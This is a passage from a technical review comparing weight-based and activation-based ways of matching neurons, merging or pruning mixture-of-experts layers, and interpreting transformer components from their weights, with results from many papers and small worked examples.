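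Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, had made a similar comparison using accuracy. Their method can match one neuron partly to several others. It works from input to output, using each layer's matching to put the next layer's incoming weights into common coordinates. They tested it on two MNIST networks with layers of 400, 200 and 100 neurons, which had accuracies of 97.72% and 97.75%. Averaging the two networks' weights without matching gave 73.84% accuracy. Averaging after matching neurons by weights gave 96.63%, and after matching by activations, 96.21%.

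In a slightly less exact version of the method, matching by activations needed about 200 images to do as well as matching by weights. It gave 24.80% with two images, 75.04% with 10, 93.47% with 50 and 95.78% with 200, compared with 95.66% for weight matching.

Singh and Jaggi's approach was less successful with deeper networks. Averaging two ResNet18 networks, each with an accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10, gave 77.00% after matching and 18.49% without it. On ImageNet, *Git Re-Basin* reported that a ResNet50 merged with the weight version of Singh and Jaggi's method had an accuracy of 1.38%, compared with 51.01% for its own weight matching. Much of the difference came from *Git Re-Basin*'s repeated passes through the layers, which let later layers correct the matching of earlier ones. With a single pass, its method reached only about 7%.

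The two methods can give similar results without pairing the same neurons. More direct evidence comes from *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024), which found that activation matching reduced the distance between two networks' weights as much as weight matching did, despite choosing pairs without using the weights. Both methods mainly aligned the directions that the weight matrices stretch most. In these networks, neurons that fire alike also tend to have more similar weights than neurons paired without matching. The weights of matched neurons could still be far apart, because both methods may have reduced the distance only slightly.

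Networks can also make the same predictions without any matching neurons. *Git Re-Basin* constructs two tiny networks that detect whether x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. One checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every example correctly, but none of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier between them. The paper suggests that ordinary training tends to avoid such solutions.

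### Matching transformers

Theus and colleagues measured barriers between separately trained GPT-2 language models. The barrier was 4.04 with activation matching, 1.57 with weight matching and 0.41 with learned matching, which starts from the weight matching and adjusts it to reduce the loss on text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these barriers multiply perplexity by about 57, 4.8 and 1.5 respectively.

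Matching neurons by weights appears to work much better here than matching them by activations, but the gap may come mostly from a rotation of the token vectors, which only the weight matching included. The activation matching came from earlier work, which Theus and colleagues cite as an example of how reordering alone can leave barriers. A fairer comparison would apply the same rotation before using activations to pair the neurons.

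Li and Shen improved on these results by adjusting both models instead of only one. Barriers fell to nearly zero for language models with 160 million parameters and were small for models with billions. Li and Shen chose the order of the neurons from the weights, kept it fixed, and used text only to learn continuous changes such as rotations. So the weights alone paired the neurons well enough for averaging to work. But the low barriers also depended on the learned changes, because weight matching by itself left a visible barrier.

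### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in separately trained models. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each of five GPT2-medium models trained from different random starting weights. They then correlated the activations of every neuron in the first model with those of every neuron in the other four. Each model has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two models involves about 9.7 billion pairs.

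Unlike cosine similarity, correlation subtracts each neuron's mean activation first. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested both scores on identifying which concept a neuron represents. Adding 1 to all activations lowered the performance of cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04, while that of correlation stayed at 0.89.

For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the four other models and averaged the four values. They then repeated the calculation after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. The difference between the two averages is the neuron's excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

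By this definition, 1,253 neurons in the first GPT2-medium model were universal. That is about 1.3% of its neurons, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another language model. A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model.

The remaining neurons may still have counterparts. A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.9 would fail the test if random mixtures reached 0.45. With 100 million tokens, chance correlations are tiny, so a high correlation for a mixture means that the other model contains the same information spread over several neurons. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

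Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons typically had larger incoming and outgoing weights, a large negative bias, and a higher cosine between their incoming and outgoing weights. The negative bias keeps them inactive on most tokens, but they occasionally fire strongly. Rotating the token vectors preserves lengths and angles, so it changes none of these properties, and an analyst can compare them across models without alignment.

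Many universal neurons responded to something simple, such as a particular word or a comma in the previous position. Neurons for single words often had near-duplicates in the same model, which complicates one-to-one matching. Some of these responded differently to variants of the word, such as those with a capital letter or a leading space, so merging them would lose some information.

### The missing comparison

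Gurnee and colleagues paired neurons by their activations and described each neuron's weights separately, but they didn't report whether the paired neurons had similar weights. Later work also relies on activations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows the same measure through training, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) correlates all pairs of neurons between two models. The 2025 and 2026 literature on language models seems to have no neuron-by-neuron comparison of weight cosine with activation correlation.

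The arc-cosine formula, adjusted for the negative bias, gives a rough idea of what to expect. If two ReLU neurons each fire on only 2.3% of inputs, a weight cosine of 0.5 gives an output correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.43 at zero bias, and a correlation of 0.5 requires a weight cosine of about 0.8. If universal neurons behave like this, their weights should be very similar once the coordinates are aligned. Uneven inputs could weaken this relationship.

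Gurnee and colleagues' models could be used to test directly whether neurons that fire alike have similar weights. For each universal neuron and its best match, one could undo the rotation between the models and compute the cosine between the two neurons' incoming weights. Random pairs from the same layers would give the chance level. A second test should pick the pairs with the highest cosines and measure how strongly their activations correlate. This would show whether similar weights predict similar firing, which is what an analyst without data needs to know.

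Such a test should treat incoming and outgoing weights separately, because neurons with similar effects need not fire together. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) examined neurons that raise or lower the probability of rare tokens in five language models. The activations of neurons that raise it had correlations with one another of only 0.004 to 0.036, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons.

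## Choosing which experts to merge or remove

Compression methods reduce the memory that a mixture-of-experts model needs by removing some experts (pruning) or combining several into one (merging). Both methods can choose experts by their weights or by their outputs. If an expert's weights reliably indicate how it behaves, choosing by weights should preserve the model about as well as choosing by outputs.

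This test is indirect because a method may succeed either by finding experts that duplicate each other or by keeping a few experts that the model can't work without. In the second case, its success isn't evidence about similarity.

### How HC-SMoE merges experts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering*, compared the two kinds of choice directly. Their method, HC-SMoE, takes 32 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. It runs every expert on every token and represents each expert by its average output vector.

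HC-SMoE starts with each expert in its own group, then repeatedly joins the two closest groups until the layer has the desired number of groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members, which is called average linkage. For example, if four experts had average outputs of 0, 1, 5 and 7, the method would first join 0 and 1, then 5 and 7, and the two resulting groups would be 5.5 apart.

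Each group then becomes one expert, whose parameters are a weighted average of the members' parameters. Members that the router selected more often count for more. The router stays the same. When it selects any member of a group, the merged expert runs instead, and when it selects several members, their router weights are added together.

### Outputs, weights and router logits compared

Chen and colleagues also grouped experts by their flattened weights and by their router logits, which are the router's scores before the softmax. The weight version still used text to count how often the router selected each expert, so only its grouping step used no data.

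They tested the versions on Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer, and averaged accuracy over four sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The original model scored 0.563, and guessing would score 0.375.

| Grouping rule | Experts left | Outputs | Weights | Router logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average linkage | 45 | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.315 |
| Single linkage | 45 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.326 |
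| Complete linkage | 45 | 0.391 | 0.368 | 0.530 |
| K-means, fixed centres | 30 | 0.320 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| K-means, random centres | 30 | 0.452 | 0.364 | 0.316 |

With average linkage, grouping experts by output similarity gave an average accuracy across four tasks about two percentage points higher than grouping them by weight similarity. More than half of that difference comes from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the output version answered 14 more of the 277 questions correctly. The weight version did better on one of the other three tasks.

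Weights beat outputs when K-means started from fixed centres, but all three versions scored below guessing, so their order means little. K-means depended heavily on its starting centres. With weights and 45 experts, starting from random centres instead of fixed ones lowered accuracy by 13 points, far more than the gap between outputs and weights under average linkage. Under complete linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members, outputs and weights scored about the same as guessing. Router logits did well only with complete linkage.

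Grouping experts by outputs had its largest advantage over grouping by weights when Chen and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts overall but let the number vary between layers. With average linkage, grouping by outputs scored 0.570 on eight tasks and grouping by weights scored 0.383, not far above the 0.344 expected from guessing. Grouping by weights may have scored so low because it merged an expert that produces massive activations. Such an expert's average output may be unusual even if its weights are not, in which case grouping by outputs would keep it separate.

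Chen and colleagues also measured how much the last layer's output differed from the original. With 45 experts, the error was 3,807 when experts were grouped by outputs, 7,572 by router logits and 9,308 by weights. If they used average linkage here too, the weight version had a larger error than the router version but much higher accuracy, so the change in a layer's output is also an imperfect guide to the loss of accuracy.

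### Distances that mostly measure length

HC-SMoE compares experts by Euclidean distance, which depends on length as well as direction. For two perpendicular vectors, the squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths. The experts of Qwen1.5-MoE have nearly uncorrelated weights, so the closest pair in weight space is the pair with the smallest weights.

If the experts' weights were exactly perpendicular to one another, average linkage would keep adding the next smallest expert to the same group. Going from 60 experts to 45 would merge the 16 smallest into one and leave the other 44 unchanged. Averaging 16 perpendicular matrices of equal length gives a matrix a quarter as long. An expert multiplies the effects of three matrices, so the merged expert's output would be only about 1/64 as long as before, and merging would amount to deleting the experts with the smallest weights.

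The same can happen with average outputs. Two experts with average outputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, although their cosine is 0. Two others with (10, 0) and (9, 3) are 3.2 apart, although their cosine is 0.95. HC-SMoE would merge the first pair. The comparison on Qwen1.5-MoE may therefore show that the length of the average output is a slightly better sign of importance than the size of the weights, and show little about similarity.

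The groups that HC-SMoE forms in other models fit this explanation. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) found in *REAP the Experts* that the method leaves many experts ungrouped and puts most of the rest into a few groups of tens of experts, especially in models with many experts per layer. The weights of experts within a group were much further apart than a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They also found that experts grouped by M-SMoE, another merging method, were not close together even after neuron matching.

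Merging experts into M groups to remove R of N experts leaves N − R − M untouched. Removing 16 of 64 experts therefore leaves 47 untouched if 17 are merged into one group, but only 32 if the merges are all pairs. In *SLEM*, Kim, Soro and colleagues (2026) restricted HC-SMoE to merging pairs. Its average score on mathematics and code fell from 45.6% to 19.7% for ERNIE-4.5, which has 64 experts per layer, and from 43.6% to 2.5% for the smaller model LFM2.

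If output similarity had identified enough duplicates, merging them in pairs should have done little damage. The number of untouched experts could also explain why complete linkage, which tends to form smaller, more compact groups, failed with outputs and weights, but not why it helped with router logits.

### Mixtral and the one-shot procedure

Mixtral is a better case for weight similarity because its experts probably started as copies of one block and still have related weights. Chen and colleagues used M-SMoE's simpler grouping procedure to compare the similarity scores on it. This procedure keeps the experts that the router uses most on the sample text and assigns each of the others to the kept expert it most resembles. The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks, on which the original model scored 0.675.

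| Experts left per layer | Outputs | Weights | Router logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.554 | 0.325 |

With six experts kept, weight similarity did better on four of the eight tasks and output similarity on the other four. Both versions chose which experts to keep by usage counts, and used similarity only to decide which kept expert to merge each of the other two or four into. The low scores for router logits suggest that this decision still mattered. The small gap between outputs and weights is consistent with common ancestry. But HC-SMoE, which repeatedly groups experts by their outputs, did better than either, scoring 0.643 with six experts and 0.573 with four.

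Weights also did slightly better than activations at matching neurons within Mixtral's groups. With four experts left, one matching method scored 0.573 with weights and 0.564 with activations. Averaging the experts without matching also scored 0.573, as one would expect if most neurons had kept the positions they had when the experts were copies. Matching by activations probably moved some neurons out of place.

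All these tests were multiple-choice, the format where merging does best. Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with several methods and also tested the resulting models on writing and code. HC-SMoE had the highest multiple-choice score, 0.542, but scored only 0.008 on creative writing, compared with 0.811 for the original model. Comparing weights and outputs might therefore give different results on tasks that require the model to write.

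### Why merging needs nearly identical experts

Lasby and colleagues argue that once two experts are merged, the router can no longer vary the balance between them. Suppose the outputs of experts A and B are perpendicular and have length 1. The router gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for one token, and 0.2 and 0.8 for another, so the layer outputs are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A merged expert that averages A and B gives (0.5, 0.5) for both tokens, a squared error of 0.18 each time.

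If the merged expert produced a fixed mixture of the two outputs, with a share α for expert i and 1 − α for expert j, the expected squared error would be the average of

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² (r − α)² ‖fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)‖²

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the router weights and r is expert i's share of their sum. The error disappears only if the router always uses the same balance or the experts give the same output. Averaging weights doesn't produce an exact mixture of outputs, because experts are nonlinear, so a real merge can add further error.

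The formula also shows why one similarity score isn't enough to choose which experts to merge. Two fairly different experts may be safe to merge if the router rarely gives them much weight, but merging two more similar ones may be unsafe if the router relies on the difference between them.

Lasby and colleagues therefore prefer pruning. Their method, REAP, scores an expert by its average contribution on the tokens that the router sends to it:

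average of pₑ(x) ‖fₑ(x)‖

REAP removes the experts with the lowest scores. An expert with a typical router weight of 0.5 and outputs of length 4 scores 2, even if the router rarely selects it. One with a router weight of 0.2 and outputs of length 5 scores 1, even if the router selects it for half of all tokens. Ranking by usage would reverse their order. With half as many experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.541 on code using REAP, close to the original 0.558 and well above the 0.397 using M-SMoE and 0.364 using HC-SMoE. All three methods used code as their sample text.

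### Judging experts by their router rows

*STUN* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tries to find interchangeable experts from the router alone. It assumes that experts with similar router rows get similar scores, receive similar tokens and so have similar expertise. It groups experts by the distance between their router rows, which, unlike cosine similarity, doesn't change when the same vector is added to every row. From each group, it usually keeps the expert whose weights are closest to the group's average. It then sets some individual weights in the remaining experts to zero.

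The last step in the argument is weak because experts that receive the same tokens may do different things with them, and the layer may need both. Selecting two duplicates together also has little benefit when the router could select one of them and a more useful expert.

Lee and colleagues compared the expert pruning in their method, STUN, with an earlier method that tries every combination of experts and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on C4 text. After removing two of Mixtral's eight experts per layer, STUN averaged 64.3% on eight tasks and the exhaustive search averaged 64.2%. For the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions, the averages were 68.1% and 67.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STUN scored 53.2% and the exhaustive search 48.5%.

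STUN can also use how often the router selects two experts for the same token, which is measured by running the model on text. For Mixtral, Lee and colleagues tried router rows alone, joint selection alone, and both, so the Mixtral results may have used text. They used only weights to prune the experts of Snowflake Arctic, which has 128 experts per layer. Removing 20% of its experts and then enough individual weights to reach a total reduction of 40% lowered its GSM8K accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.3%. Without a comparison with removing a random 20% of the experts, we can't tell whether the router rows helped.

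Later tests suggest that STUN's approach doesn't work well on all models. When Liu and colleagues used STUN to remove a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, the model scored 0.000 on code and 0.348 on multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would give. When they removed experts at random, it scored 0.554 on code and 0.684 on multiple-choice questions. With half of Mixtral's experts removed, however, STUN was among the best methods.

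### AIMER's score for a single expert

Liu and colleagues' own method, AIMER, uses no text and doesn't compare experts at all. It writes all N weights of an expert as one vector w and divides their average absolute value by their root mean square:

AIMER(w) = ‖w‖₁ / (√N ‖w‖₂)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The weights (3, 3, 3, 3) score 1, the maximum, and (6, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.5, the minimum for four weights. Weights drawn from a bell curve centered at zero score about 0.80. AIMER removes the experts with the highest scores, whose weights are most even in size.

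AIMER gives two identical experts the same score, so it can't recognise duplicates. Reordering neurons or flipping signs leaves the score unchanged, but rescaling the matrices can change it even when the expert still computes the same function. For example, if all three matrices have normally distributed weights of the same typical size, multiplying the up matrix by 3 and dividing the down matrix by 3 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.63.

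Despite this, AIMER did well when Liu and colleagues tested five models on 16 benchmarks and ranked the methods in each category. It had the best average rank on four models and tied with STUN on Mixtral. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts removed. The methods that need text used 4.2 million tokens of C4.

| Method | Basis | Code | Writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
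|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.619 | 0.644 | 0.862 | 0.737 |
| AIMER | weights | 0.361 | 0.413 | 0.579 | 0.638 |
| REAP | outputs and router weights | 0.046 | 0.226 | 0.849 | 0.628 |
| Activation norm | output lengths | 0.000 | 0.522 | 0.341 | 0.697 |
| STUN | router rows | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.342 |
| Smallest weights removed | weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.372 |
| Random | none | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.409 |

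AIMER beat REAP on code and lost to it on mathematics, both by clear margins. Its top ranking shows that it was the most balanced method, but it did not necessarily preserve the model well. On OLMoE, where AIMER also ranked first, the pruned model scored 0.013 on code, compared with 0.056 when experts were removed at random.

Some of the collapses in the table may come from losing super experts, the few experts that create massive activations. Su and colleagues found three of them in an earlier version of this model. Randomly removing half the experts would keep all three only about one time in eight. If AIMER tends to keep such experts because their weights are unusually uneven, it would perform well without measuring similarity. Checking which experts each method removed would test this.

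AIMER scores a model's experts in seconds, while REAP takes hours, but much of that difference comes from the amount of text REAP processes. HC-SMoE used about 65,000 tokens, roughly 1/64 as many as REAP, and finished in under five minutes on Qwen1.5-MoE.

### Do AIMER's remaining experts differ more?

Liu and colleagues also checked whether AIMER's choices relate to the experts' outputs. They ran 4,096 tokens of C4 through the experts, computed the CKA similarity between the outputs of every pair in a layer, and compared the average before and after pruning. With half of ERNIE-4.5's experts removed, average CKA fell by 9.1% under AIMER, so the remaining experts' outputs were more distinct, and rose by 15.0% under STUN. With code as the input, it fell by 8.4% under AIMER and rose by 11.4% under STUN.

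AIMER made the remaining experts more distinct in all six combinations of model and pruning rate, on both kinds of text, which is evidence that the weights contain some information about outputs. STUN's result on ERNIE-4.5 is also informative, because grouping experts by router rows should have removed redundant ones and left the rest more distinct.

The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues report only relative values, and standard CKA has a high chance level with so few tokens. For outputs with 2,048 dimensions and 4,096 tokens, that level can reach 0.33. Distinct experts don't guarantee a working model either. When STUN removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, average CKA stayed the same, but the model could no longer write working code. Removing half of ERNIE-4.5's experts by activation norm lowered average CKA by 6.9%, the second-best result, but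 the model scored only 0.004 on code and 0.046 on mathematics.

### What the sample text leaves out

AIMER's advantage on code depended on the text that REAP used. C4 contains little code, partly because its creators removed every page with a curly bracket. Such text would give REAP little evidence of the importance of an expert needed mainly for programming. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with programming exercises in place of C4, and with mixtures of the two. The table gives the results with half the experts removed.

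| Scoring method | Qwen3 code | Qwen3 writing | Qwen3 multiple choice | ERNIE code | ERNIE writing | ERNIE multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP, C4 | 0.046 | 0.226 | 0.628 | 0.012 | 0.199 | 0.592 |
| REAP, code | 0.590 | 0.285 | 0.596 | 0.457 | 0.204 | 0.577 |
| REAP, half code | 0.545 | 0.329 | 0.666 | 0.434 | 0.218 | 0.586 |
| REAP, one quarter code | 0.547 | 0.301 | 0.670 | 0.301 | 0.236 | 0.598 |
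| AIMER, no text | 0.361 | 0.413 | 0.638 | 0.163 | 0.217 | 0.598 |

When code replaced only a quarter of the sample text, REAP beat AIMER on code in both models and did at least as well on multiple-choice questions. AIMER was still better at writing on Qwen3. So choosing experts by their weights worked better on code than choosing them by their outputs only when the outputs came from text with almost no code. Using weights still has a practical advantage, because someone who doesn't know what the model will be used for can't be sure what the sample is missing.

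The amount of text also matters. When Liu and colleagues varied the C4 sample for REAP between 0.5 and 2.1 million tokens, scores changed noticeably on about half the benchmarks, with some rising and others falling. Lasby and colleagues found that code accuracy fell sharply for several compression methods, in some cases to zero, when they used C4 instead of code.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this dependence. Chen and colleagues ran HC-SMoE with C4, mathematics problems and questions about code. Average accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, and they concluded that the choice of text has a negligible effect. But in the REAP results above, multiple-choice scores changed by only a few points even when the code score rose from 0.046 to 0.590.

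### Weight-based merging in SLEM

SLEM, published in October 2026, uses weights both to choose experts and to merge them. Kim and colleagues train a network to turn each neuron's gate, up and down weights into short codes and to rebuild the weights from those codes. SLEM compares the codes of all neurons in two experts, which can come from different layers, and pairs experts with a high average similarity. It then matches their neurons, merges the codes and turns them back into weights.

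All codes have length 1, so for each type of matrix, the average cosine over all pairs of neurons equals the dot product of the two experts' average codes. The score therefore doesn't depend on neuron order, but two experts with very different neurons can have the same average code.

Kim and colleagues compared SLEM with HC-SMoE after removing a quarter of the experts.

| Model | General knowledge, SLEM | General knowledge, HC-SMoE | Mathematics and code, SLEM | Mathematics and code, HC-SMoE |
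|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 | 54.8 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| OLMoE | 47.1 | 51.5 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 58.7 | 65.3 | 53.8 | 45.6 |

The weight-based method did better on mathematics and code in every model, while the output-based one did better on general knowledge in two of the three. HC-SMoE again used C4, which may have lowered its accuracy on code.

SLEM's advantage could come mainly from how it merges pairs rather than from choosing similar ones. When Kim and colleagues merged randomly chosen pairs in one test, merging codes worked better than averaging weights directly. They didn't compare random pairs with similar ones under otherwise identical conditions, so the experiments don't show how much the choice of pairs matters.

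### Output-based pruning in late 2026

In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) choose a set of experts to keep whose average outputs represent those of the whole layer. Their method PEEP first picks the expert whose average output points in the direction that accounts for most of the layer's average outputs, giving more weight to frequently used experts. It then removes that direction from the other experts' average outputs and repeats. A second method, DCEP, also uses how much each expert's outputs vary, and picks experts so that every removed expert has a close substitute among those kept.

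They justify this by measuring how many independent directions the average outputs occupy, which was at most about 65% of the number of experts. But such measures also fall when some vectors are longer than others. For example, if 64 average outputs are perpendicular and one is three times as long as the rest, the stable rank, one of these measures, is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the largest squared length. That gives 72/9, or 8, although no two experts are alike.

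With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts removed, DCEP averaged 56.6% on general tasks and 60.9% on mathematics. REAP averaged 55.9% and 57.3%, and random removal averaged 48.2% and 10.9%. For the mathematics tests, Wang and colleagues used mathematics problems as the sample text. AIMER could not have used that text, and the comparison included no weight-based method.

We can't fill that gap by comparing their scores with AIMER's. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, REAP scored 48.0% in their test and 80.4% in Liu and colleagues' test, with half the experts removed in both. The two groups used different versions of the model and different sample text.

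Wang and colleagues also tested their methods without knowing how often the router used each expert. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at 50%, the average over all tasks fell from 57.1% to 46.1% for PEEP and from 58.8% to 51.0% for DCEP. Both were still well above random removal (about 30%) but below REAP (56.6%), which scores every expert separately and ignores similarity. So even output similarity isn't enough to choose experts well without knowing how much the model uses them.

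## Reading what a component does from its weights

To learn what a component does from its weights, researchers usually compare the weights with the model's vocabulary. Each row of the embedding matrix E is the vector with which the model starts processing one token. The unembedding matrix U has one column per token and turns the final token vector into a score for each possible next token. Every layer adds its output to the same token vector, so multiplying a component's output by U gives an idea of which tokens the component makes more likely. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this vocabulary projection. The method assumes that U can decode intermediate states throughout the model.

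To see which tokens a neuron promotes, we multiply its down column by U. If the down column is (1, 2) and the columns of U for "cat" and "tax" are (1, 1) and (2, −1), the scores are 3 and 0, so a positive activation promotes "cat". The dot products of the gate and up rows with the rows of E suggest which tokens the neuron responds to.

### An attention head as a table of token pairs

An attention head performs two calculations. It assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then multiplies the weighted sum of their vectors by a matrix W_VO and adds the result to the current token's vector. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe the second calculation with the table

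M = E W_VO U

The entry in row s and column t measures how strongly the head promotes token t when it attends only to token s.

For example, suppose the embeddings of "France" and "Egypt" are (2, 1) and (1, 2), W_VO swaps the two coordinates, and the columns of U for "Paris" and "Cairo" are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The head turns France into (1, 2), which scores 1 for Paris and −1 for Cairo. It turns Egypt into (2, 1), which scores −1 for Paris and 1 for Cairo. Without the swap, France would score −1 for Paris, so the link between countries and capitals comes from the head's weights.

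Real vocabularies have 50,000 to 130,000 tokens, so M has billions of entries. Elhelo and Geva therefore collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token's entry is among the k largest in the first token's row, with k usually 10 or 25. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. In a random row of 50,000 entries, a given token would be in the top ten 0.02% of the time.

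The table shows what the head would do with bare embeddings. In a running model, earlier layers have already changed the token vectors, so the table needs checking.

### Checking the table in a running model

Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last token through U, and counted how often the expected token was in the top k. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between this frequency and the score from weights was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only about 0.45 for the locations of famous works. These correlations were nearly the same whether the heads attended normally or only to the last token. But for finding a word's last letter, normal attention lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36.

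Both scores use U to decode the head's output. The correlations therefore show that bare embeddings can often replace real inputs, but not that the decoded tokens affect the model's answer.

Removing heads tests this more directly. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Results were less clear for other relations, such as comparatives ("big" to "bigger"), where removing the heads also lowered accuracy on control tasks, from 92% to 63%. Because the experiments removed up to 150 of the model's 1,440 heads, they show that the scores identify relevant groups of heads, but not that the description of each head is right.

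The table also leaves out the first calculation, which determines which tokens a head attends to. A head could map countries to capitals perfectly but almost never attend to a country. A table of token pairs also cannot describe functions that depend on idioms or a token's position.

### Why early layers are harder to read

To describe heads without a list of relations, Elhelo and Geva took each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B and listed the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_VO lengthens most, along with the five tokens the head promotes most in response to each. They gave these lists to GPT-4o, which found a pattern in 62% of the heads. It found patterns in 60–96% of the heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but in 20–60% in the early and last layers. GPT-4o's judgement of whether a pattern existed matched human judgement in 80% of the cases compared.

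In early layers, the problem probably comes from U rather than E. An early head's inputs are still close to the embeddings, but its output passes through many layers before reaching U, and those layers can respond to directions that don't correspond to any particular token. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features for later ones. In the last layers, outputs soon reach U but inputs have changed the most since the embedding, which may be why GPT-4o found fewer patterns there too.

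### Comparing a neuron's inputs with its output

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compute the cosine of each neuron's down column with its own up row and with its own gate row. Their basic classification uses only these two cosines and needs no vocabulary. Reordering the neurons or rotating all token vectors doesn't change either cosine. Flipping the signs of the up row and down column together doesn't change the up-down cosine, but it reverses the sign of the gate-down cosine, so they ignore that sign. They then sort neurons into six classes using a threshold of 0.5.

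| Down column compared with up row | Down column aligned with gate row | Down column not aligned with gate row |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Neither | proportional change | orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might have the gate row (0, 1), with (1, 0) as both its up row and its down column. For the input (2, 3), SiLU turns the gate value of 3 into 2.86, the up value is 2, and the neuron adds their product, about 5.7, to the first coordinate. For (−2, 3), it subtracts 5.7. The neuron therefore increases the magnitude of the first coordinate when the second is clearly positive. With the down column (−1, 0), it would push the first coordinate in the opposite direction.

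In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and up to half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. Cosines between random vectors in this model's 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.018, so chance can't explain values above 0.5. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between up rows and down columns was positive in early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues had found negative cosines mostly in early layers of GPT-2, which has no gates, so the pattern depends on the architecture.

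Gerstner and Schütze then compared the weights of six neurons in OLMo-7B with the neurons' activations on 20 million tokens. An enrichment neuron whose weights pointed to "review" was most active where a review was likely to follow, for instance after the description of an e-book.

A depletion neuron for "again" was harder to predict. Its up row pointed towards "again", while its gate row and down column pointed away from it. The cosine between the gate and up rows was −0.72, so if the inputs had no preferred direction, the gate and up values would both be positive on only about 12% of them, but the neuron often had positive activations. It sometimes promoted "again" instead of suppressing it. For example, if "again" is weakly present, the gate value might be −1 and the up value 2. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, so the activation is −0.54. Multiplying the down column by this negative activation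 reverses its direction, so the neuron's output points towards "again".

These checks cover only six neurons, all in late layers and chosen because their vocabulary projections were clear, so they don't show how often a neuron's class predicts its effect. A low cosine between two rows also doesn't prove that they detect different concepts. The perpendicular rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use two perpendicular rows to detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that seem to do this.

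A single neuron can respond to several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into separate directions without running the model. They look for directions that give extreme scores to a few tokens and scores near zero to the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, removing one such direction selectively disabled one of the neuron's responses or its promotion of one concept.

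### Blocks with an exact decomposition

A gated block without its activation function adds (g·x)(u·x)d for each neuron. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained models with such bilinear blocks and decomposed their weights. For a chosen output direction r, the block's output along r is

Σᵢ (r·dᵢ)(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀQx

where the symmetric matrix Q contains the contribution of every pair of input coordinates. Its eigenvectors v and eigenvalues λ turn the output into a sum of squares:

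xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

With all terms included, this is exact for every possible input.

If a single neuron has the gate row (1, 0), the up row (0, 1) and r·d = 1, its output along r is x₁x₂. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². For the input (2, 3), this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. If either coordinate is zero, the two terms cancel and the neuron contributes nothing along r.

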